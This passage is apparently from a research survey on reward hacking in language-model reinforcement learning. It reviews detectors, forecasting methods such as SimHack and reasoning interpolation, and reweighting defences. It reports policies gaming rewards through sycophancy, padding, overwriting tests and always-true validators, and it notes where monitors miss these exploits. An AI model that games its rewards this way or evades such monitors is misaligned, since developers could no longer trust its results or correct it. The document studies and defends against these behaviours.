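An Auditor is more useful if it also detects exploits that its Hacker never tried. The researchers trained ARA on one kind of hacking and tested it on the others. The first three numeric columns give the detection AUC, and the last three show how much hacking remained after policy training with Llama-2-7B.

| ARA trained on | AUC, sycophancy | AUC, length | AUC, code | Sycophancy | Tokens | Gaming rate |
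|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | – | – | – | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Detection transfers well between sycophancy and length padding, but poorly between either of these and code exploits. A two-dimensional map of the reward model's activations fits this pattern, with sycophantic and padded answers nearly overlapping and gamed code in a separate cluster. Sycophancy and padding may both earn reward by looking helpful. The researchers acknowledge that an Auditor for code probably needs code exploits in its training data, and training on all three kinds together reduced detection performance only slightly.

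The last three columns look more encouraging than the AUCs justify. An Auditor trained on length detects gamed code with an AUC of 0.55, close to chance, yet gaming fell from 61.3 to 51.6 percent. The gate itself may explain this, because it lowers the reward of every answer the Auditor rates as suspicious, correctly or not. The KL penalty stays the same, so it counts for more and the policy changes less. An ordinary KL penalty without any Auditor did about as well in these cases, with 48.5 percent gaming, 58.3 percent sycophancy and 268 tokens. The researchers do not report results for a random gate with the same average strength, which would show how much of the effect comes from detection.

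Hacking spread between domains more easily than detection did. A Hacker trained only on code became more sycophantic, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, though it had not been rewarded for agreeing with users. A Hacker trained only on sycophancy gamed 28.3 percent of coding problems, up from 4.2 percent. A developer who blocks an exploit in code should therefore still check the model's conversations, because an Auditor trained on code would miss much of the hacking there.

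The paper also reports that training the Hacker on all three tasks produces more hacking than training it on any one of them. Its figures support this only for length, where the combined Hacker had a hacking rate of 78.1 percent and the specialised one 52.3 percent. For sycophancy and code, the combined Hacker hacked slightly less than the specialised one.

### Where the labels come from

The Auditor needs examples of both genuine answers and exploits, and the researchers checked the genuine ones against ground-truth metrics, so ARA still requires measuring true quality. If developers have hidden tests for every programming problem, they could use those tests as the reward and would have less need of an Auditor. The method makes most sense when they can verify a modest set of answers but not all the answers produced during training.

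Simpler interventions also require knowing the true reward or which answers are hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already picked up hacking from its example answers. Subtracting a flat penalty for each detected hack during reinforcement learning brought hacking below 20 percent while the true reward kept improving, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. Removing the hacked examples before the first round of fine-tuning instead kept hacking near zero throughout the later training. An Auditor could be worth training if it learns to recognize hacks from a small sample and can then detect them in new answers, but the poor transfer to code suggests the sample must include the right kinds of exploit.

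### A frozen Auditor and a changing policy

The Auditor and the Hacker both stop learning before the second stage, so the Auditor is never trained on exploits that the policy discovers but the Hacker missed. The contest in the first stage should make the Auditor harder to evade than one trained on a fixed set of examples, but the Hacker had a limited number of steps and its own KL penalty, so high accuracy at the end of the contest is only modest reassurance. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a broader study of detectors used during reinforcement learning, found that accuracy before training did not predict success during it, and that no method fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance.

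Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, updates its defence as the policy changes. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores, and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. Each time, it can add one written penalty to a list, such as a penalty for stacking several questions into one. A smaller judge model then checks every new answer against the list and subtracts 0.5 points for each match. A penalty stays on the list until none of the sampled answers triggers it.

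They tested this on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in counselling and creative writing, and used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality. The table gives averages over the late checkpoints, with the best checkpoint's result in brackets.

| Task | Benchmark, reward model only | Benchmark, Dynalize | Reward model's score, without and with Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.39 (3.69) | 3.84 (3.92) | 1.00, 0.92 |
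| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 56.0 (58.9) | 60.8 (62.1) | 12.19, 10.93 |

The run with the lower reward-model score produced better answers in both tasks. Dynalize also beat the best checkpoint of the ordinary run, so stopping that run earlier would not have achieved the same result. Without the penalties, about 60 percent of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

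But Dynalize reacts to habits after they appear. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as they had in the ordinary run until the list included a penalty for that habit. ARA tries to find exploits before the policy does, and could in principle block one the first time it appears. An Auditor could combine the two approaches by starting from the Hacker's exploits and continuing to learn from the policy's answers, but this would require fresh labels during training.

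As an alternative to adding a detector, Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the bad habits Dynalize had found, then trained a policy on the new version. The policy still hacked the retrained model, and adding Dynalize again gave better results. This supports ARA's use of a separate check during training, but provides little evidence about whether that check should be frozen.

### Follow-up work and replication

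In a later paper, *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on ARA, instead start with a policy that has finished training and try to work out what it learned to pursue. They train a new reward function to tell the policy's answers from those of the model before reinforcement learning. A second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, then breaks this function's score into many separate features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. The researchers mark a feature as suspect if, on a small set of known hacks, it adds reward and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual.

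This splits the reconstructed reward into a clean part and a hacking part. Further training can then reward only the clean part, or use

repaired reward = clean part − η × hacking part

where η sets the strength of the penalty. A third option allows the hacking part up to a ceiling, typically 10 to 20 percent of its original average, and raises the penalty whenever the policy exceeds it. All of these work by removing or subtracting, so they avoid the problem that negative scores cause for ARA's gate. They also tell developers which features they are penalizing, whereas the Auditor gives only a probability.

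Beigi and colleagues report detection AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91 on three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for a simple threshold on the proxy reward. They also report that the repaired models kept their other abilities to within 3 percent. These AUCs are higher than the Auditor's, but the exploits and test sets differ, and the Auditor's test was designed so that the proxy score would not help. The method needs examples of the hack it is meant to find, and it starts only after the policy has learned to hack.

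*IR³* is therefore not a replication of ARA, and no independent group appears to have published one. Wang and colleagues cite ARA in their survey but do not test it. The ARA researchers list about 72 hours of training on eight Nvidia A40 processors, so a university laboratory could afford a replication. It would be most informative if it used a larger model, raw reward scores that can fall below zero, and exploits that the Hacker had no chance to find.

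## Warning signs before hacking takes over

The detectors described so far mostly judge one answer at a time. Developers also need early warning that hacking may take over a long training run as a whole, so they can pause it, close the loophole or change the plan.

### How early is early enough

A useful warning sign appears early enough for people to act before hacking begins, and rarely appears in runs where hacking would not have occurred. How early it must appear depends on how fast the exploit spreads. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known exploits in a reward and tracked how the policy learned to use them. One exploit's share of high-scoring answers rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 training steps, while another's took 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent. A developer who evaluates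 the model every 25 steps could miss the first rise entirely, but would evaluate the model at least five times during the second.

Checking more often produces more false alarms. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 20 checks on a run without reward hacking have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. Keeping that chance under 10 percent requires a false alarm rate of about 0.5 percent per check.

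A rising proxy reward isn't enough to warn of hacking, because the reward rises both when the policy improves and when it learns an exploit. Reading a sample of answers works better, but only once exploits are fairly common. If the policy produces an exploit once in 100,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing none, and a developer would need to read about 300,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. If a sample of 1,000 contains no exploits, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. At a rate of 0.3 percent, a training run that samples 256 answers per step would still reinforce about three exploits every four steps.

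### Reaching rare exploits with borrowed reasoning

The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate exploit rates that are too low to measure by ordinary sampling. It generated about 1,200 programming problems for training and testing, each with a checker vulnerable to one exploit and a hint that a model could use to work out the exploit. For instance, one checker accepts a validator submitted with the solution, so any solution passes if its validator always returns "true". A second, secure checker tests whether the solution works. The model under study, the *subject*, was GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers.

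The method, *reasoning interpolation*, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the subject on examples that go straight from the problem to the exploit, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the *donor*.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers. It still produced a working exploit about 34 percent of the time, and its reasoning generally showed that it meant to.
3. Place the first few words of the donor's reasoning at the start of the subject's reasoning, and let the subject continue from there.
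4. Count the exploits, and correct for the fact that the subject would rarely have started that way by itself.

Because the fine-tuning in step 1 never touches the reasoning, the donor should still reason in the subject's style. The correction in step 4 is *importance sampling*:

estimated exploit rate = average of E × p(prefix) / q(prefix)

E is 1 if the completed answer is an exploit and 0 otherwise. p is the probability that the subject would have written the borrowed prefix, and q is the probability that the donor would have. EleutherAI averages over the attempts at each problem and then over problems.

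Suppose half of the donor's answers start with a question about what the checker fails to test, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the subject's. Each such prefix gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 100 borrowed prefixes include 50 of this kind, and 10 of those lead to an exploit, the estimated exploit rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 100, or 1 in 50,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 150,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such exploit.

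The estimate is right on average if the donor can write every prefix that the subject can, but in practice it is nearly always too low. Suppose one in 1,000 of the subject's answers also reaches the exploit after an ordinary opening that the donor almost never writes. A hundred borrowed prefixes will almost certainly miss this opening, so the estimate will stay at 1 in 50,000 when the true rate is about 50 times higher. In the rare case that the donor does write the opening, its huge weight makes the estimate far too high.

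EleutherAI compared the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling, usually 64 answers per problem, at several points in the subject's training:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

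Through checkpoint 15, the estimates are too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They also fluctuate, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose. Later they exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. A low estimate is therefore not evidence that a run is safe.

Much of the error comes from the early exploits. EleutherAI searched the subject's reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5 percent of the exploits came from reasoning that contained no such word, compared with 16.7 percent at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits looked accidental: ordinary reasoning had happened to produce code that the checker wrongly accepted. The donor's prefixes all lead towards deliberate exploits, so they don't reflect how most early exploits arise.

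### What the trend in the estimates predicts

The trend in the estimates across checkpoints was more informative than their size. For each of eight exploit types that need deliberate reasoning, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates against the logarithm of the checkpoint number and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10 percent. The AUC was 0.90 with checkpoints up to about step 6 and 1.00 with checkpoints up to about step 14. Around step 14, the measured rate over all exploits was still below 1 percent, and it passed 10 percent about 30 to 60 steps later.

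The source of the prefixes mattered. At the later cutoff, prefixes from a donor in another model family gave an AUC of 0.82, while prefixes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request gave 0.52, no better than guessing. Claude's prefixes were unnatural for the subject model and seldom led to exploits. With 100-word prefixes, the subject model exploited 18.6 percent of the time after its own donor's reasoning and 0.9 percent of the time after Claude's.

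The perfect AUC is limited evidence that the method works. The test covered 16 cases, six in which the exploit took hold and ten in which it didn't. Eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mainly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that were not. Only two came from the exploit-trained model, and EleutherAI says that is too few to draw a conclusion.

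The model tested also learned by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning. According to EleutherAI's main account, those examples covered different exploits from the ones it tested. But its training details list the 611 test problems as the training data, and the reported number of passes through the data fits that set better. If those details are right, the method predicted which exploits a model would learn from direct examples, which is only weak evidence that it can predict the exploits a policy would discover for itself.

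EleutherAI had wanted to use reinforcement learning. Its earlier post, *Investigating reward hacking*, describes training Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same kind of problem. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were honest solutions with bugs that a weak checker had missed.

The group then fine-tuned several models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, GPT-OSS-20b and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 each found about 35 percent. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20b still exploited about 25 percent of the time and Qwen less than 5 percent. So models that are equally able to find exploits can differ in how often they use them, and a warning threshold set on one model family may be wrong for another. The training set-up also affects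 how often a model exploits, since Wu and Tang's Qwen models readily learned to overwrite their tests under reinforcement learning.

### Signals inside the model

The model's activations might reveal early exploits that leave no trace in the written reasoning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains simple classifiers on activations and reports that signs of hacking often appear there before they appear in the finished answer. This could help to stop an answer before it is finished, but it doesn't show how many training steps remain before hacking dominates. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction has a similar limit, because its score rose along with the hacking rate.

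*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks for an earlier stage, in which a model has learned to predict what the evaluator will accept but does not yet exploit that knowledge much. Two judge models mark whether the policy's reasoning assesses its solution against the intended task, whether it predicts the evaluator's verdict, and whether it identifies a way to exploit the difference. The paper also probes the model directly. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models where the probe found this knowledge. Safety training could partly suppress the hacking while the knowledge remained, so such a probe may flag models that never go on to hack.

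The survey by Wang and colleagues lists two other proposals. One alters the policy's answers during training to see whether the evaluator's score depends on superficial features. The other flags answers whose representation in the reward model lies far outside the usual clusters.

### Forecasting onset before training starts

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast the onset of hacking before the training run begins. They define onset as the point at which half of the sampled answers are hacks. Their simulator replaces the language model with three probabilities for each training prompt: that the policy's answer will be correct, a hack, or something else.

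Each simulated step has two parts. The simulator first draws answers for the prompts scheduled at that step. With 16 answers to a prompt, it might draw three correct ones, one hack and 12 others. It then updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those not in the batch. In outline,

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

Here α strengthens or weakens what the policy already tends to do, and β adds tendencies that spread from other prompts. Both depend on the answers just sampled, each weighted by how its reward compares with the others in its rollout group, as in GRPO.

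The actual update works on log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose a prompt starts with 29 percent correct answers, 1 percent hacks and 70 percent other answers. The log-odds of a hack relative to other answers are log(0.01 / 0.70), or −4.2. If training leaves the correct answers' log-odds unchanged, adding 2 to that number raises hacks to 7 percent, and adding 5 raises them to 60 percent.

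Deng and colleagues give each pair of prompt and behaviour two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects other pairs and one for how they affect it, and combine the lists to calculate each influence. With 992 prompts and two behaviours, using a separate number for each influence would take almost 4 million numbers. They fit the lists to a few real training runs, the *reference runs*, by choosing the values that make the behaviour observed at each step most probable. To forecast a new run, they measure the starting model's behaviour on each prompt, then simulate the planned training many times to get a distribution of onset steps.

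The data come from 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems, which took about 9,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. In 305 of them, the policy could overwrite its tests, as in Wu and Tang's experiment. In the other 20, it could pass the tests by hard-coding the outputs of the examples in the prompt.

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that used the same training recipe. They then forecast the median onset for the 4-billion-parameter version under eight recipes that differed in learning rate, number of answers per prompt and order of prompts. The forecasts were off by 11.3 percent on average, or about 11 steps for an onset at step 100. The simulator mostly ranked the recipes correctly by risk, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between forecast and actual onsets.

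Five real runs of each recipe predicted the median onset of five others less well than the simulator did, with an error of 23.5 percent and a rank correlation of 0.67. This is because onset varies so much by chance that five runs estimate the median poorly, while the simulator can produce 100 runs. The 20th percentile matters more than the median to a cautious developer, because only one run in five starts hacking before it. At that percentile, the simulator and the five real runs did almost equally well, with losses of 7.9 and 8.3 percent.

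The recipe with a low learning rate, one of the eight, makes the average look slightly better because both methods had an error of exactly zero on it. This is probably because hacking seldom took over before those runs ended, in which case the paper counts the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9 percent.

### Why the starting rate is not enough

A simpler forecast would use only how often the starting model hacks. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) treats hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. Deng and colleagues credit it with showing that the initial hacking rate helps predict onset. In their own runs, however, a policy that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach onset. This may be partly because the definition of a hack includes failed attempts to tamper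 with the tests, and those attempts earn no reward.

The training recipe also affected when hacking began, even with the same starting model. Sampling more answers per prompt made it start earlier, probably because rare exploits turn up sooner in a larger sample. Putting easy problems first also tended to make it start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering groups the hard problems at the end, where there are few correct answers to compete with a hack.

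They used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same prompts from a hand-designed set meant to delay hacking, then ran real training with each. Hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orderings, and the share of correct, unhacked answers before it began was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. The standard orderings included one that put the most hackable prompts first, so the gain over a random order may be smaller. A developer would get about twice as many usable training steps, but the policy could still hack under the new orderings, so the developer would still have to stop training in time.

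The simulator can also rank prompts by how strongly a hack on one spreads to the others. In the hard-coding environment, the top-ranked prompt was a grid-colouring problem for which the policy returned the example outputs and zero for everything else. Most answers that passed only the visible examples were ordinary mistakes, but the rarer hard-coded answers eventually dominated training, so counting failures by type would have directed attention to the ordinary mistakes.

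SimHack works only where developers can already recognise the hack, because each answer in the reference runs needs a label. The reference runs must also use the same pool of prompts and find the loophole. If a small model never finds a loophole that the large one can use, its runs can't be used to forecast that hack. The tests covered two known loopholes and two small models from one family, and all eight recipes in the main test used the overwriting loophole.

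The ten reference runs used about 133 A100-hours, as much as two or three runs of the larger model. To measure the starting behaviour, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 prompts, about a million in all, whereas a typical run of the larger model samples about 50,000. Sampling takes less compute than training, and one measurement can be reused for every recipe with the same starting model, but the paper doesn't report the compute for this step separately.

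### Planting a bias so that onset is known

In an ordinary run nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so it is hard to say whether a detector's alarm was early or late. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL to solve this. A judge model scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge looks for one planted feature. The policy trains on

reward = clean score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

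The rewarded features were certain words, a warm closing tone, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. The policy received only the total reward, but the researchers recorded both parts. They trained Qwen3-4B separately with a bonus for each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. Training on HealthBench with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

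The researchers dated the onset to the point when the average reward exceeded the average clean score by a set amount and the feature also appeared in a set share of the answers with near-perfect rewards. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result as the reference, with the earliest and latest as a range. At the gap thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12, 16 to 24 percent of all answers earn the bonus, so this onset comes well before the halfway mark used in SimHack.

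Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested detectors that received the answers and total rewards but not the separate scores. Their own detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that compares early and late answers, guesses what the exploit is, measures how often it occurs and narrows down the step where it began. The fixed monitor is a language model that reads three answers and their reasoning from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately.

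| Dataset and planted feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |
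| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

RHDA's estimate fell within the range in four runs and five or six steps before it in the other two. The fixed monitor missed three of the six runs. When it was also given the reward, it still missed three, and its errors on the others grew. A medical answer that ends by inviting further questions looks harmless on its own, and the exploit becomes visible only when nearly every high-scoring answer ends that way.

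RHDA reads the complete log after training, so it is not yet an early-warning system. During a live run, it would not have the late answers, where the exploit is obvious, to compare with the early ones. Its explanations were also less reliable than its dates. It reported the tone exploit as padding with remarks about the answer, which might have led a developer to change the wrong part of the reward.

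The odds ratio in the table may offer an earlier sign. It divides the odds that a good answer has the feature by the odds that a poor one does, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Features with higher ratios in the first 60 steps generally took over sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers it appears in. They also report that the pattern held when they changed the size of the bonus. Yet with a bonus of either 0.3 or 1, the VerInstruct format feature had a higher ratio than the HealthBench words and still took over much later. The ratio is at best a rough guide, and a developer can calculate it only for features that someone already suspects.

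### Reconstructing the reward after training

The method in *IR³*, described earlier as a repair for a policy that has already learned to hack, can also help to find out what happened in a run. It needs neither the reward model nor the training logs. As the first section explained, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), up to rescaling. Working backwards,

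r = β × log(trained probability / starting probability) + a constant for each prompt

An answer that training made eight times as likely must therefore have received about 2.1β more reward than one whose probability stayed the same. Beigi and colleagues estimate this reward from samples alone by mixing one answer from the trained policy with four from the starting model and training a network to pick out the trained policy's answer. The network's learned score is the reconstructed reward.

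Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstructed reward on five policies trained with known reward models, and its rank correlation with the real reward was 0.81 to 0.89. New policies trained on the reconstruction won 46 to 49 percent of comparisons with the originals, where 50 percent would mean a judge could not tell them apart. But the reconstruction covers everything training rewarded, good and bad, and separating the two takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack. They leave using the method during training as an open problem.

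### Lead time, requirements and false alarms

| Method | When the warning comes | What it needs | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning interpolation | Some 30 to 60 steps before exploits pass 10 percent | Token probabilities at several checkpoints, examples of the exploit, a donor model | None in ten negative cases at the best threshold, but eight were easy |
| SimHack | Before the run starts | Labelled reference runs that hack, many answers from the starting model | Not reported; median onset off by 11.3 percent |
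| RHDA | After the run, from its logs | Answers and rewards from many steps | No test on honest runs |
| Fixed monitor | During the run, in principle | Answers and reasoning from sampled steps | No test on honest runs; one alarm came 146 steps early |
| Reward reconstruction | After the run | Answers from both models, 100 to 500 labelled hacks | AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 for single answers, no rate for whole runs |

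The last column has the largest gaps. CHERRL produced two runs that never hacked, but the detector tests used only the six that did. Two runs without hacking would have been too few anyway, since a detector that raised no alarm on either could still raise false alarms in more than 70 percent of such runs. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5 percent would take 59 runs without hacking and no alarm on any of them. Deng and colleagues plan to release their 325 runs with the answers from every step, and any in which hacking never took over could be used for this test.

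## Reweighting groups of training data and answers

An average over all prompts can hide an exploit that works on only some of them. Group reweighting gives more weight to the groups of data where a model does worst. Researchers developed it to stop models from doing poorly on unusual examples, and some have since proposed it as protection against reward hacking. How well it protects depends mainly on the score used to identify the worst groups.

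### What an average hides

Suppose 80 percent of the training prompts are easy and 20 percent are hard. If true quality rises by 0.2 on the easy prompts and falls by 0.3 on the hard ones, the average still rises by 0.1.

Real hacking can be just as uneven across types of task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model that learned to edit videos by calling software tools. One reward scored the finished edit, and a process reward scored the steps along the way. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the reward for finished edits fell. The model went on gathering evidence without committing to a result, and 44.1 percent of its attempts were truncated, compared with 0.3 percent when it was trained with only the reward for finished edits. It scored lower than in that run on every type of task except Fine Cut, so a developer who tested only Fine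 Cut would have missed the damage.

Phasing out the process reward during training largely solved the problem. The model then matched the simpler run on three other task types (0.568 against 0.559) and improved more on Fine Cut, by 0.141 instead of 0.050.

### Group DRO

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) minimises a model's loss on its worst group instead of its average loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested it on datasets where a misleading cue usually predicts the right label. In one, most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary model classified 97.3 percent of test photographs correctly on average, but only 60.0 percent in its worst group.

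*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the algorithm. Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to one. After measuring a group's loss, the software sets

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(η × group's loss)

and rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. The step size η controls how fast they change. The model's own update for each group is then multiplied by that group's weight.

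For example, suppose two groups have equal weights, losses of 0.1 and 0.5, and η = 1. The products are 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and 0.5 × e^0.5 = 0.824, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.40 and 0.60. After five updates with the same losses, the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88. Once the second group's loss falls below the first's, the first group's weight starts to rise again.

Group DRO did little for two of the three datasets when Sagawa and colleagues trained the models until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1 percent on celebrity photographs and rose only from 65.7 to 66.4 percent on a language task. It rose to 76.9 percent on the bird dataset, although the paper's text reports no improvement. When the loss is near zero in every group, the losses differ too little to guide the reweighting. Stopping training early left enough error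 for the method to raise worst-group accuracy from 25.0 to 88.3 percent on the celebrity photographs and from 66.0 to 77.7 percent on the language task, while average accuracy fell by less than 3 points.

In reward-based fine-tuning, one minus the reward can serve as the loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group reweighting to GRPO, sorting prompts into groups by difficulty during training. A low-scoring group probably needs more practice if the reward comes from an answer key, but if it comes from a reward model, the low score may have another cause.

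### Finding the groups during training

Developers often don't know which groups matter. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, let the training process find them. They believe theirs was the first use of group invariant learning, which aims for equal performance across groups, in reinforcement learning. Their method alternates between two updates:

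1. A classifier attached to PPO's value function estimates the probability that each answer belongs to one of two groups. The update changes the classifier so that the groups' average returns (total rewards) differ as much as possible.
2. The policy trains to maximise the average return − β × the variance of the group returns.

The classifier thus acts as an adversary that searches for the split on which the policy performs most unevenly. In the experiments, one group's reward rose quickly and fluctuated, while the other's rose slowly and steadily.

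For two equally large groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap. With β = 1 and returns of 3 and 1, the objective is 2 − 1 = 1. Lowering the better group's return to 2 raises the objective to 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. The policy can raise the objective by doing worse on the better group whenever the gap exceeds 1/β. This is wasteful unless that group's lead comes from an exploit, when it is useful. Group DRO doesn't create this incentive, because its objective depends only on the worst group's loss.

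The method also varies the KL penalty:

reward = reward model's score − η × P(high group) × KL

Here η sets the overall strength of the penalty, and P(high group) is the classifier's probability that the answer belongs to the group with the higher return. An answer with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the penalty of one with a probability of 0.1. Zheng and colleagues expected that restraining the policy where it already scores well would prevent hacking, and they wanted to let it explore where it scores badly.

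The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges compared its answers with those of models trained in other ways. Each cell gives the shares of comparisons that the new method won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Compared with | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 65.8%, 8.4% | 38.0%, 9.5% | 44.2%, 30.8% |
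| PPO with a KL penalty | 38.7%, 25.8% | 28.5%, 10.8% | 37.1%, 20.2% |
| DPO | 30.5%, 26.5% | 30.3%, 13.2% | 32.1%, 22.3% |

PPO with a KL penalty is the fairest comparison, because PPO without one became unstable on the dialogue data and tended to produce meaningless text. Most of the advantage came from the variance penalty. With GPT-4 as the judge, the full method's win rate against PPO with a KL penalty exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 points on harmful prompts, 22.8 on helpfulness and 16.4 on summaries. These margins fell to 1.0, 3.9 and 4.9 points without the variance penalty, and to 6.7, 15.4 and 8.4 without the adaptive KL penalty.

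Zheng and colleagues also tested the models on news articles, which were absent from training. According to GPT-4, the method lost to PPO without a KL penalty in 32.2 percent of comparisons on Reddit summaries, but in only 12.8 percent on news summaries. They take this as evidence that the policy generalises well. The lower loss rate may also mean that the unpenalised PPO model did badly on unfamiliar articles, since the rate depends on both models.

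All these tests measured which answers judges preferred. Judges can prefer an answer for the same superficial features that a reward model overrates, and nobody counted exploits or checked answers against known facts. The results show that judges preferred the method's answers to PPO's, but not how much of the improvement came from less hacking.

### Reweighting single examples

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, reweight individual training examples instead of groups. For each batch, they compute the weights that make the loss as large as possible, within a limit ρ on how far the weights may move from equal, and then update the model using those weights. With ten examples and ρ = 0.2, the two examples with the lowest losses drop from a weight of 0.1 to zero, and the one with the highest loss rises from 0.1 to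 0.3. With ρ = 1, the example with the highest loss gets all the weight.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model this way, then used the same ρ to train a policy with PPO. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the policy's scores on two unfamiliar datasets.

| ρ | Reward model, RewardBench | Policy, HHH Alignment | Policy, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 66.9 | 59.9 |
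| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.1 | 61.6 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 67.1 | 59.6 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 66.4 | 59.6 |

The reward model improved slightly at small values of ρ and became much worse at 0.4 and above. Mandal and colleagues explain that a large ρ requires the reward model to be robust to too many possible changes in the data. Wrong labels probably contribute too, because a mislabelled comparison has a high loss however good the reward model is. The gain at ρ = 0.2 was uneven, as the score rose from 66.8 to 71.4 percent on reasoning but fell from 45.0 to 42.5 percent on hard chat comparisons.

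The policy improved clearly only at ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 1, the reward model did worse than guessing, yet the policy trained on it scored within half a point of the standard one, so the policy tests were probably too insensitive to show much about the reward. DPO, which has no separate reward model, benefited from larger values, scoring best on MT Bench at ρ = 0.4 and on HHH Alignment at ρ = 0.8. No single setting suited all three kinds of training, and the study did not measure reward hacking.

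### Exploits that reweighting cannot see

When developers rank groups by proxy reward, the weights inherit the proxy's errors. Suppose the policy learns an exploit that works on every prompt:

| Data group | Proxy, before | Proxy, after | True quality, before | True quality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Hard questions | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

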